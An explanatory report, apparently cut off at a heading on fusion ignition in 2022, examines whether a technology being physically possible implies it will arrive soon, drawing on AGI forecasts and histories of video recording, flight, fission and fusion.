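# Does "not impossible" mean "soon"? Feasibility and timing in forecasts of AI and other technologies

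## What the expectation says, and the stages between possible and in use

Technology forecasters try to predict which machines and techniques people will have, and by when. They extrapolate trends, survey experts and compare new projects with old ones. Some also reason from physics. If no known law of nature forbids a machine, somebody can in principle build it, and if many people want it, it seems natural to expect it soon. Much of the current interest in this reasoning comes from its use on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work.

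The physicist Michio Kaku stated the expectation plainly in Prospect's *The impossible made possible*. He sorted things that people call impossible into three classes. Class I includes invisibility, force fields and star ships, which break no known law of physics and which he thought might be possible "within a few decades to a century". Class II includes time travel and travel through wormholes, which also seem to break no law, but which he put centuries to millennia away. Only Class III, which includes perpetual motion machines and seeing the future, conflicts with physics as we know it.

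Star ships and wormholes both pass this test, yet their predicted dates differ by a factor of ten or more. Something besides the laws of physics must explain the difference, and Kaku attributes it mostly to engineering, since opening a wormhole and holding it steady would take enormous energy. He also put the teleportation of atoms in Class I and the teleportation of a whole person in Class II, although the same quantum theory applies to both.

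Qualifications like these get lost easily. *The impossible physics of Harry Potter*, a review of Kaku's book in The Christian Science Monitor, said that Class I impossibilities "could be just around the corner", leaving out Kaku's qualification that they might take a century.

### The argument and its missing premise

Written out, the reasoning is short:

1. No law of nature forbids X.
2. People want X.
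3. So X will come soon.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is about what is possible, the second is about demand, and neither contains a date or a rate. Both premises were true of antibiotics in 1500, more than four hundred years before the drugs came into use. People were dying of infected wounds, and the moulds that make penicillin already grew on their bread.

To get to "soon", the argument also needs the premise that people will put in enough effort, of the right kind, to finish the remaining steps in the time stated. Whether they will depends on how hard each step is, how many steps there are (including ones nobody has noticed yet), and how much money and skilled labour will go into them. In a crude model, if W is the work that remains and r is the amount people complete each year, the wait is W/r years. Learning that X breaks no law of nature shows that W is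 finite, but gives no value for W or r.

The philosopher David Chalmers is unusually careful about where the timing enters. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out what he called the evolutionary argument for human-level AI:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI (before long).
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

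Chalmers used "defeaters" to mean disasters, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. The conclusion includes the words "before long" because the second premise does. He supported that premise by pointing out that evolution worked without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the job much faster.

That may well be right, but "much faster than evolution" is a weak constraint. Animals have had nervous systems for over 500 million years, so engineers who worked a million times faster would still need five centuries. Chalmers's argument requires no more than this, because he defined "before long" as within centuries. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half. If "before long" meant within ten years, the argument would have the same form, but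 its second premise would need a great deal of evidence that the history of evolution cannot supply.

Evolution serves in this argument as an **existence proof**, a case in nature that shows a capability is possible. The term comes from mathematics, where a proof that some number exists need not include a method of finding it. Similarly, birds showed that a heavy body can fly, but for nearly all of human history that didn't help people to fly. Chalmers also noted that a critic could resist even the claim of possibility, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck or a history too complicated for people to reproduce. He still thought the argument made at least a first-glance case.

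### Possible, eventual, soon

"X is possible" gives no date. "X will come eventually" adds that people will keep trying and that nothing will stop them for good, but it also gives no date, so no length of waiting can refute it. "X will come soon" is the only one of the three claims that can be proved false by a deadline passing. In this report, "soon" means within one or two decades unless a source gives its own figure.

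One can consistently accept the claims about "possible" and "eventually" and reject the one about "soon". The economist Robin Hanson did so in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, an older collection of experts' answers. He expected computers as capable as brains to displace people from almost all jobs, and thought the economy might then double every month. He expected such computers within about a century if engineers manage to emulate brains in software, and in two to four centuries if they do not.

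Another weakness of the word "soon" is that it leaves out what the timing is being compared with. Hanson argues in *When Is "Soon"?*, a comment on Chalmers's paper, that a forecast is more useful when it says that one thing will happen quickly compared with some other thing that matters. A cancer patient, for example, needs to know whether the cancer will kill before researchers find a cure, or before the patient's children have grown up. If everything else sped up a hundredfold, a cancer that grew ten times faster might be no worse. The same applies to any forecast that gives a date, since fifteen years is soon for a student choosing a profession but a long way off for a company with loans to repay in three.

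### The five stages

A forecaster also has to specify which stage of a technology's development they are predicting. A workable design, a laboratory prototype and a product in most homes are often decades apart. The table lists five stages and when the video recorder reached each.

| Stage | Meaning | Home video recording |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | No law of nature rules it out, whether or not anyone knows how to build it | Always; Oberlin Smith published the idea of magnetic recording in 1888 |
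| Technically feasible | Someone knows a route to building it, even if no one has yet done so | Late 1940s, when engineers had both television and good tape recorders for sound |
| Demonstrated | A first working example exists, at any cost and reliability | 1951 |
| Delivered | A version works reliably enough, at a bearable cost, for ordinary users | 1975–77 |
| Diffused | The technology has spread through an economy | Late 1980s in the United States |

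What is physically possible doesn't change over time, though people's knowledge of it does. Magnetism worked the same way in the Bronze Age as it does now. Something physically possible may still not be technically feasible, because there may be no usable way to achieve it. Built In's *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?* points out that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain finely enough to produce intelligent behaviour, but a simulation down to the level of atoms would be totally infeasible.

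The later rows of the table leave out some complications. In November 1951 John Mullin and Wayne Johnson, engineers at the singer Bing Crosby's company, played back television pictures from magnetic tape. The pictures were blurred, and the tape had to run past the head at about nine metres a second. Five years later the American company Ampex got round the speed problem by spinning the heads across a wider tape, and sold the machines to broadcasters for about $50,000 each. Households had to wait for Sony's Betamax (1975) and JVC's VHS (1976), and by 1977 an American family could buy a recorder for about a thousand dollars. Roughly one US household in a hundred owned one in 1980, and about two in three by 1990.

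Someone who saw the blurred pictures in 1951 and predicted video recording "soon" would have been right about television networks, with years to spare, but wrong, or at best borderline, about families. A home product took about 25 years and general ownership more than 35, even though the demonstration had already shown that video recording was possible.

Other technologies have taken as long. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) traced 13 innovations from invention to widespread commercial use, including the car, the mobile phone, the cash machine and the video recorder. They took from 20 to almost 70 years. An earlier UK Energy Research Centre review of 14 innovations found an average of 39 years, according to a column in Business Standard (2017). Products that replaced an existing one took 29 years on average, and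 products for new markets took 42. People tend to expect much shorter times. UCC's *How long does energy innovation take* reports that some energy engineering students at the Irish university first guessed that a new technology of their own would take eight to ten years to reach 20% of its market.

A **reference class** is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go, and these 13 or 14 innovations make a convenient one. But all 13 succeeded, so the spans measure how long successful innovations took, not how many inventions never got anywhere. The estimate depends on which class is chosen, as the gap between 29 and 42 years shows. It also depends on when a technology counts as mature, and Gross and colleagues found no agreed definition. Some researchers measure until an energy source supplies about 1% of the world's energy, while others measure the time a technology takes to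 go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. Gross and colleagues also cite critics who think the usual picture is too slow, with nuclear power in France and improved cooking stoves in rural China as quick cases.

The stages are labels for what a forecast is about, and real projects do not go through them in order. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) reviewed the research on innovation and concluded that technologies seldom go straight from basic research to deployment. Developers try things, reject or refine them, and may release them at any point. Video recording, for example, reached broadcasters as a finished product decades before the home version arrived.

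People discussing AI often treat the last two stages, when a technology exists and when it is in use, as one, though some forecasters separate them. In 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said he suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in "much less than 5 years", and allowed another one to five years for it to spread into white-collar work. Lockwood, whose website collects such predictions, records both parts. Quoting only the first part turns the remark into a forecast about employment that Amodei did not make.

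### From "no physical law" to a date for superintelligence

*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an August 2024 essay by the LessWrong forum user HunterJay, makes the argument from physics with almost nothing added. HunterJay reasons that humans show general intelligence can exist and that human thought is computation, so there is "no physical law stopping us" from building another general intelligence out of computer chips, given "enough time and resources". HunterJay gave even odds of AGI by 2029, and of superintelligence, a system that significantly exceeds people at most or all useful tasks, by 2032.

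HunterJay bases the dates mostly on evidence other than the sentence about physics, and acknowledges in a footnote that the words "enough time and resources" are probably the crux of any disagreement about timelines. AI systems had reached human scores on one test after another, and chips were doubling in performance for their price every two to three years. Researchers also had many untried ideas. If text for training ran out, they could turn to video, then to synthetic data, then to methods that learn more from less. Any of these trends or ideas could fail even if the sentence about physics is true.

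HunterJay's essay cites estimates of the brain's computing power that run from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, a range it calls "hilariously wide", and a theoretical limit of about 10^48 per second for each kilogram of matter. Even the highest estimate is a factor of 10^20 below that limit, so physics is very unlikely to halt progress just short of the human level. But the same headroom existed in 1950 and will exist in 2060, the year by which HunterJay thinks AGI is 90% likely, so the whole range from 2029 to 2060 reflects uncertainty about the missing premise.

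*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get smarter. The report estimates that effective computing power, which combines hardware, spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and it weighs this growth against the diminishing returns that research tends to run into. Those are claims about effort and difficulty, which the bare argument leaves out. The estimates could be wrong, and the report allows that progress under present methods may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

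Its definition of AGI also differs from HunterJay's. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while HunterJay means one that can do most or all of the economically and politically useful things a human can do, including much physical work. Two forecasters using these different definitions could agree on every fact about AI and still give dates years apart.

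### Four answers to the argument

Some people think the argument from "possible" to "soon" is stronger than its logic suggests, because possible things tend to arrive sooner than experts expect. Nick Bostrom and David Deutsch have each defended a general principle that links what nature allows to what people can achieve. Others grant that human-level AI is possible but reply that its timing depends mostly on how difficult it is and how much effort people put in. A third group holds that human-level AI is not practically possible, even if physics permits it. Some forecasters hold that if a technology is possible and people work seriously on it, it has some chance of success each year, and they use a formula to turn that chance into a range of likely dates.

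## The case for expecting possible technologies soon

### From "not forbidden" to "eventually"

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can make any change to the physical world that the laws of nature don't forbid, "given the right knowledge".

The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes Deutsch's argument. If physics allowed some change but no technology could ever bring it about, whatever its makers knew, that permanent failure would itself be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation, and that the explanation of this one would have to be a law of nature or follow from one. A law of nature would then forbid the change, which contradicts the assumption that physics allowed it.

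A critic could reject the premise that every such regularity has an explanation. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some body of knowledge would be enough, not whether anyone will find it or how long that would take. Deutsch's example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is a fusion reactor. Physicists are confident that no law forbids one, so he calls building it "a matter of knowing how". In *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from the book's ninth chapter, he describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He also thinks that nobody can foresee knowledge that people have yet to create, so it is hard to see how his principle could yield a date.

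Deutsch makes the same distinction between possibility and prediction in his physics. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposed restating fundamental physics in terms of which transformations can be caused and which cannot. He contrasted this with the usual aim of predicting what will happen from initial conditions and laws of motion.

Deutsch applied the principle to AGI but did not conclude that it was near. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that AGI must be possible, because a computer can in principle simulate a brain, but that the field had made no progress in six decades. In a talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent. The book and the essay came out about a decade before ChatGPT, but better chatbots alone would not have changed his mind, because he had already written in the book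 that a program could get much better at imitating people without coming any closer to thinking.

Deutsch's principle is about what people could do, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a claim about what they will do. His **technological completion conjecture**, from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Basic" limits the conjecture to capabilities such as crossing an ocean by air, so it doesn't cover every design of airliner.

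Bostrom argues that neglected technologies get easier to develop as instruments and theories improve. A once formidable project may eventually take very little effort, or people may reach the same capability by an indirect route. He therefore thinks funding decisions affect when and in what order capabilities arrive, but not which ones people end up with.

He gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but too difficult for people ever to develop, even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop before the technologies are developed. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, broadens the claim to "all technological capabilities" that physics allows, but keeps the condition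 about continued effort and the word "eventually".

Bostrom also explained how we can know more about the distant future than about the near future. He gave the example of a traveller on a five-hour journey. It may be very hard to predict where she will be after one hour, but easy to predict that after five hours she will have arrived. Someone who believes the completion conjecture is in a similar position, except that nobody knows how long the journey is.

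### Experts who said "impossible"

A forecaster who moves from "eventually" to "soon" needs evidence about speed. Some people look for it in cases where experts wrongly said that something could not be done. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected such cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), and a reader's page, *Quotes* (2025), gives long extracts from it. Clarke divided the mistakes into failures of nerve, in which a critic has all the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead, and failures of imagination, in which the critic reasons well but nobody has yet discovered the decisive fact.

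His best example of a failure of nerve is a 1926 calculation by a professor named A. W. Bickerton, who set out to show that shooting at the Moon was a foolish idea. A projectile must reach about 7 miles a second to escape the Earth, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", contains less than 1,500 calories a gram, so Bickerton concluded that it could not lift even itself.

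Clarke found two errors. Kerosene and liquid oxygen hold more energy for their weight than nitroglycerine does, as the rocket pioneers Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had explained years earlier. More importantly, the fuel doesn't have to escape the Earth's gravity. A rocket burns its fuel near the Earth and passes the energy to a small payload. If an explosive has a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight into space, the rocket needs at least ten pounds of it for each pound of payload. The half-ton Soviet probe Lunik II hit the Moon in 1959, and its rocket burned several hundred tons of fuel to send it there.

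Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. By the 1860s astronomers were using the spectroscope to work it out from starlight. The chapter on Comte, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), also contains what became Clarke's first law: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call it impossible. His second law is that people find the limits of the possible only by going past them, and his third is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic".

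None of these laws gives a time, and Clarke said he left timing out on purpose: "My only concern is with what, not with when." He also said that, at the present rate of progress, he could not imagine an achievable feat taking more than a hundred years. But the figure seems to have been rough, since Testerman Sci-Fi Site's *Part 3 of Arthur C. Clarke Quotes* gives the 1983 wording as "the next few hundred years".

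When Clarke named dates, he was sometimes too cautious. In a novel he wrote in 1947, he put the first Moon landing in 1978, nine years too late, and he recalled that most people at the time thought even this was wildly optimistic. He also made much bolder forecasts, and according to Time's *Science Fiction*, he expected people to contact intelligent extraterrestrials by 2030 and achieve immortality by 2090.

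The waits in Clarke's examples vary enormously. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before Sputnik. Events proved Bickerton wrong after 33 years. In the 1880s a biographer of Charles Babbage, who had designed mechanical computers, wrote that Babbage's machine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever. Electronic computers arrived some sixty years later. Clarke also praised the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon for imagining flying machines. Bacon was right that they were possible, but the first aeroplane came more than six hundred years later.

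So Clarke gives good reason to distrust an expert who says "never", but rejecting that claim still leaves open whether the technology will take one year or six hundred.

### Why an invention can look distant until it arrives

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists closest to them.

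The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley put groups of three students in a room that slowly filled with smoke, and five of the eight groups did nothing. In related trials, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people look to one another to see whether it is acceptable to show alarm, and that a fire alarm makes it acceptable even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He predicted that no event short of AGI itself would make it acceptable to show alarm about AGI.

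Yudkowsky gave several reasons why the last years before a technology arrives can look like all the earlier ones. Not knowing how to build something feels the same to a researcher fifty years before its invention as it does two years before. Researchers also tend to judge the remaining work by how hard it would be with current tools, but tools improve. He estimated that one computer-science graduate could do in a week what the whole neural-network field had barely managed about five years earlier.

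He also tested how much knowledge lay behind confident long forecasts. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He reasoned that anyone who knows what AI cannot do in ten years should easily be able to name something it cannot do in two.

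A commenter on the essay modeled this with a 20-sided die that you roll until you get a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. You can know in advance that your last estimate will be far too long, but you can't correct for it, and you have made no mistake. If an invention has a 1-in-50 chance of arriving each year, a reasonable forecaster will say "fifty years, on average" every year until it arrives.

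But the model doesn't support "soon". It puts the chance that the invention arrives in the next two years at 1 − (49/50)², or about 4%. Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise. He wrote that people had also been saying "fifty years" sixty years earlier, and that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. That objection applies to confident short timelines as much as to long ones.

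### One team, in one country

Yudkowsky also argues that the date of an invention depends on the people who know most, while most forecasters have only average knowledge of the field. The first aeroplane needed one team that understood how to control a glider. Nearly everyone else thought the problem hopeless, but their opinion made no difference and was poor evidence of how far that team had got.

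The economist David Friedman argued in Cato Unbound that opponents are unlikely to block a useful technology, because its developers need to introduce it "only somewhere". Countries differ in their politics, religions and prejudices, and one willing country may be enough. He added that people who would resist a sudden change often accept a gradual one, as they did with artificial insemination, then IVF, then embryo selection.

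This answers active prevention, one of the "defeaters" in Chalmers's argument, and makes an early arrival more likely. If any one of many countries can go first, the date depends on the fastest country rather than the average. But the willing country must also be able to do the work, which is easy for a fertility clinic and very hard for a technology that needs a large share of a rich country's engineers.

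Friedman still thought human-level AI unlikely within a decade or two. He wrote that computers with the power of a brain might come in a few decades, but the program to run on them could come next week, next century or never. He also distrusted confident long-range forecasts, citing AlphaGo, a Go program that beat the best human player when experts had thought such a program was at least five to ten years away.

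### Powered flight, 1899–1908

The Wright brothers began working on flight in 1899. In a later legal deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur said that people then used human flight as their "standard of impossibility". He and Orville came to think otherwise largely because so many animals, with such different bodies, could fly. They took this existence proof as a reason to try. Wilbur opened his first letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, in May 1900, by calling himself "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*.

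Their gliders disappointed them in 1901, and Wilbur's famous remark belongs to that year. It survives in three versions, all of them recollections:

- In a retrospective account that Mississippi State University quotes, Wilbur wrote that he had predicted men would fly some day, but "not be within our lifetime".
- In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he said he had told Orville that men would not fly for 50 years.
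- Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time prints that version as though Wilbur had said it in 1901.

Yudkowsky uses the fifty-year version, which Wilbur told to an audience that was giving him a gold medal and would probably have enjoyed a story about his own bad prediction. Still, his two accounts roughly agree, since he was 34 in 1901, and it seems safe to believe that he was discouraged and thought success was decades away. The brothers kept working anyway. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings themselves, and by 1902 they had a much better glider.

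Outsiders' doubts are easier to check because newspapers and magazines printed them. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* quotes an editorial published 69 days before the first flight. The newspaper guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a flying machine, reasoning from how long evolution had taken to produce birds. On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb asked in print how a pilot could ever stop without falling. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reproduces the passage.

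In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb stopped just short of saying "never" and made the answer depend on "the requisite scientific discoveries". He mistakenly thought flight still needed a new discovery about nature, when the Wrights already had most of what they needed. He also argued from the designs he could think of. The essayist Gwern Branwen has since made the general point that ruling out one route to a technology does not rule out the others.

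The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* dates the first powered flight to 17 December 1903. The longest of that day's four flights lasted 59 seconds, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. By October 1905 the brothers had a practical aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, and they first flew in public in 1908. Wilbur's estimate of fifty years was far too long by any of these dates.

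### Nuclear fission, 1933–1942

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Newspapers reported the speech the next day, so this remark is much better documented than Wilbur Wright's.

Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, but nobody knew of fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms one by one, which used far more energy than it released, and he was right that this would never run a power station. His mistake was what Clarke calls a failure of imagination, because he did not allow for a self-sustaining reaction.

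The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a reaction within weeks. He realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would spread from atom to atom. Many years later, he recalled that the idea came to him while he was crossing a London street, annoyed by the report of Rutherford's speech. His 1934 patent application already describes a neutron chain reaction. But Szilard did not know which element would work, and he spent several years investigating the wrong ones.

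The discovery that uranium splits supplied the material for a chain reaction, but Enrico Fermi, who would build the first reactor, was still doubtful. Yudkowsky reports that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from Szilard's later recollection of a conversation in which Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that useful fission energy, if possible at all, was fifty years away, but he admits he has lost the citation, so that remark should carry little weight.

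Fermi's team started a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech and three or four years after the discovery of fission. Much of that speed came from the war. Clarke thought atomic energy was inevitable once people knew of fission, but that without the war it might have taken "the better part of a century". In the simple model where waiting time is work divided by effort, the discovery of fission greatly reduced the remaining work, and the war greatly increased the effort.

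### Cases chosen for their endings

Writers who cite flight and fission know that both succeeded, and they choose these examples because a famous person doubted each one shortly beforehand. Such cases show that a technology can arrive soon after a famous person doubts it, but not how often this happens.

Suppose, as in the die model, that each of a hundred possible inventions has a 1-in-50 chance of arriving in any year, and that an expert on each says "fifty years". About four of the inventions will arrive within two years. Even if every expert judged the odds perfectly, those four will look foolish and be quoted long afterward, while the other ninety-six forecasts are forgotten.

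Defenders can reply that they are making a narrower claim, that expert doubt is weak evidence of distance. The claim can be put as a formula. Call an invention "near" if it will arrive within five years and "far" if it will not. Then:

odds of near after hearing doubt = odds of near before × (share of near cases with doubt ÷ share of far cases with doubt)

Suppose experts are doubtful in 80% of near cases and 95% of far ones. The fraction is then about 0.84. If someone gave an invention a 5% chance of being near before asking the experts, their doubt should lower it only to about 4.2%. On these numbers, the defenders are right that the experts' doubt makes very little difference. But ignoring that doubt still leaves only a 5% chance that the invention is near, and that estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the state of the tools or the number of people working on it.

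The 80% is also a guess. Measuring it would require listing important inventions without first looking at what experts said about them, then finding out what the leading researchers expected five years before each arrived. Fission would be hard to classify, because Szilard took a chain reaction seriously while Rutherford and Fermi doubted it. Yudkowsky's answer is that outsiders could not have known at the time that Szilard was the one to listen to.

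Confident optimism may be just as poor a guide. When readers of the site MetaFilter discussed the essay in 2017, one objected that AI had "the exact opposite problem" because it had been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. If experts say "ten years" however far away a technology is, their optimism is as uninformative as the doubts about flight.

Yudkowsky himself concluded that researchers should start work on making AGI safe without waiting for a universally accepted sign that it is near. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. His advice holds even if AGI is not near, as long as nobody can be confident it is far away.

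## The case that possibility says little about timing

A person can accept everything Clarke and Yudkowsky wrote about mistaken experts and still hold that a forecaster learns almost nothing about when a technology will arrive from knowing that it is possible. A forecaster who knows the physics perfectly can still be wrong by a factor of ten about both how much work remains and how much effort people will put into it.

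In the strongest version of this view, forecasts based on feasibility are usually too early. People who first see that a goal is possible know the main obstacle and have some idea how to get past it. They do not yet know the smaller obstacles behind it, each of which takes time and adds another chance of failure. Surprises sometimes shorten the work, as the discovery of fission did, but sceptics think surprises that lengthen it are much more common.

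### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s on, described a mistake he called the **first-step fallacy**, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Researchers who make this mistake treat an early success as the start of a continuous path to their goal, then count any improvement, however trivial, as progress towards it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that such claims are like saying the first monkey up a tree was on its way to the Moon.

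A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the Moon, but the Moon is 384,000 kilometres away and the monkey can climb no higher than the treetop. Dreyfus thought early AI programs had reached a similar limit because they lacked common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found the same reasoning in later decades. People hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and they said similar things about IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's method of searching through chess positions contributed little to the systems that now hold conversations, whereas GPT-3's successors share its basic design and can do far more. So a system hailed as a first step sometimes does lead to much further progress, but people make similar announcements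 about systems that don't.

Mitchell also explains why people are so bad at judging how much work remains in AI. They are mostly unaware of how complex their own seeing, walking and talking are, so they assume that chess is hard and that walking down a crowded pavement is easy. When a machine wins at chess, it then seems to have done the difficult part already.

Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, apply the charge to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They object to the idea that surprisingly fast recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. The objection to "inevitable" is fair, but their own expectations have held up poorly. They listed mathematics among the things LLMs could not yet do, and AI systems have since earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mitchell acknowledges those medals in *Jagged Intelligence*, her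 June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She now puts more weight on the complaint that forecasters rely on test scores, which she considers a poor guide to how a system will perform in real work.

An argument that commits the first-step fallacy can still have a true conclusion, so identifying the fallacy doesn't show that the goal is far away. The Wright brothers' first powered flights were a first step, and within two years the brothers had a practical aeroplane. They already understood lift and steering, so they had a fair idea of what was still missing. The criticism is strongest against forecasters who have an early success but can't say what is still missing.

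### Promises as a way of raising money

Forecasts also come from developers who need support for their projects. *Failed technology futures* (Geels and Smit, 2000) reviews past predictions of how information and communication technology would change traffic, and identifies seven features that point to common pitfalls. Geels and Smit argue that developers naturally start with sweeping promises and make more modest assessments later, because the promises themselves affect what happens. A project without a product has to attract money and staff, and a bold promise attracts more of both. In a companion chapter, *Lessons and pitfalls from failed technology futures* (2000), they describe the opposite habit with established technologies, which people expect to keep developing in the same direction forever.

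*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) extends this to AGI. It uses "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now, which lets the excitement last much longer. The term fits the claim that AGI will come "eventually" much better than it fits a forecast for 2028, which people can check that year. A founder who profits from predicting a date may still be right, so it is sensible to give that date less weight rather than dismiss it, and to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

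### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists had worked out the main reactions in stars by 1939, and the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Stars and the bomb showed that fusion was possible, but neither was much help in designing a power station. The Sun holds its fuel together with its enormous gravity, and its core gives off less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap. A bomb releases its energy all at once. Still, in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades.

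Researchers even knew what they had to achieve. A reactor must heat its fuel to about 100 million degrees and keep it hot and dense for long enough. In the usual formula, which the British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955, the quantity that matters is

n × τ

where n is the number of fuel particles per cubic metre and τ (tau) is the confinement time, roughly how long the fuel would hold its heat if the heating stopped. At break-even, the fusion power equals the power needed to heat and confine the fuel. For deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, this takes an n × τ of very roughly 10^20 seconds per cubic metre. Other fuels need at least ten times as much, and temperatures at least five times higher, according to the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). So engineers had an exact target, but no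 way to calculate how many years it would take to reach it.

The 1976 plan was unusually explicit that timing depended on funding. Its planners gave five dates for a demonstration reactor, one for each of five funding programmes, which they called Logics.

| Programme | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research continues at an arbitrary level | Might never come |
| Logic II | Budgets grow, but new projects wait for money | Early 21st century |
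| Logic III | Ample within limits; projects start when the science justifies them | Late 1990s |
| Logic IV | Money is a secondary limit; many problems tackled at once | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met immediately | Around 1990 |

The physics is the same in every row, but the dates range from 1990 to never. The planners estimated that the work from 1978 to the first working demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in the dollars of the time, or roughly $75 billion today. They also warned that the dates depended on results in physics and engineering, and on how much risk the programme would take. If it moved to each new machine with fewer proven results, it could aim for an earlier date on the same budget.

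By 1990 planners in the American fusion programme had a target date of about 2020, and a few years later it was about 2025. In 1996, after budget cuts, the programme dropped its target date and turned mainly to the science of hot plasmas. As of October 2026 nobody has built a fusion plant that supplies a grid.

### Was it only the money?

Supporters of fusion reply that governments never paid for the plan. *Two Historic Fusion Documents Published* (2001), a notice about the plan's republication, states that neither the funding nor the intermediate machines followed. On this account, fusion isn't late, because the United States chose something close to Logic I and got the result the planners had predicted for it.

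This explanation is quite strong, but it also supports the sceptics' main point. Everyone knew that fusion was possible, and nearly everyone wanted cheap energy without smoke, but the funding still didn't come. Anyone who predicted from possibility and demand that fusion power would arrive in the 1990s failed to account for Congress's decision about funding.

It is less clear that full funding would have produced a reactor by 1990 or 1998. The American programme was only about a third of the world effort in 1976, and no other country has built a demonstration plant either. One large machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in Princeton, was built. It was a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot fuel with magnets, and was supposed to reach or nearly reach break-even. At its best, in 1994, it produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, around a quarter of the power used to heat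 the fuel. In the early 1980s physicists had discovered that tokamaks lose heat faster as heating power increases, which made everyone's target harder to reach.

ITER, a much bigger tokamak in France, has had seven partners since 2006 and tens of billions of dollars in funding. In 2024 its managers scheduled the first deuterium-tritium operation for 2039, and the machine will not generate electricity. More money in the 1970s and 1980s would very probably have brought fusion closer, perhaps by decades, but the planners' dates also relied on assumptions about the physics, some of which turned out to be too optimistic.

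### Ignition in 2022

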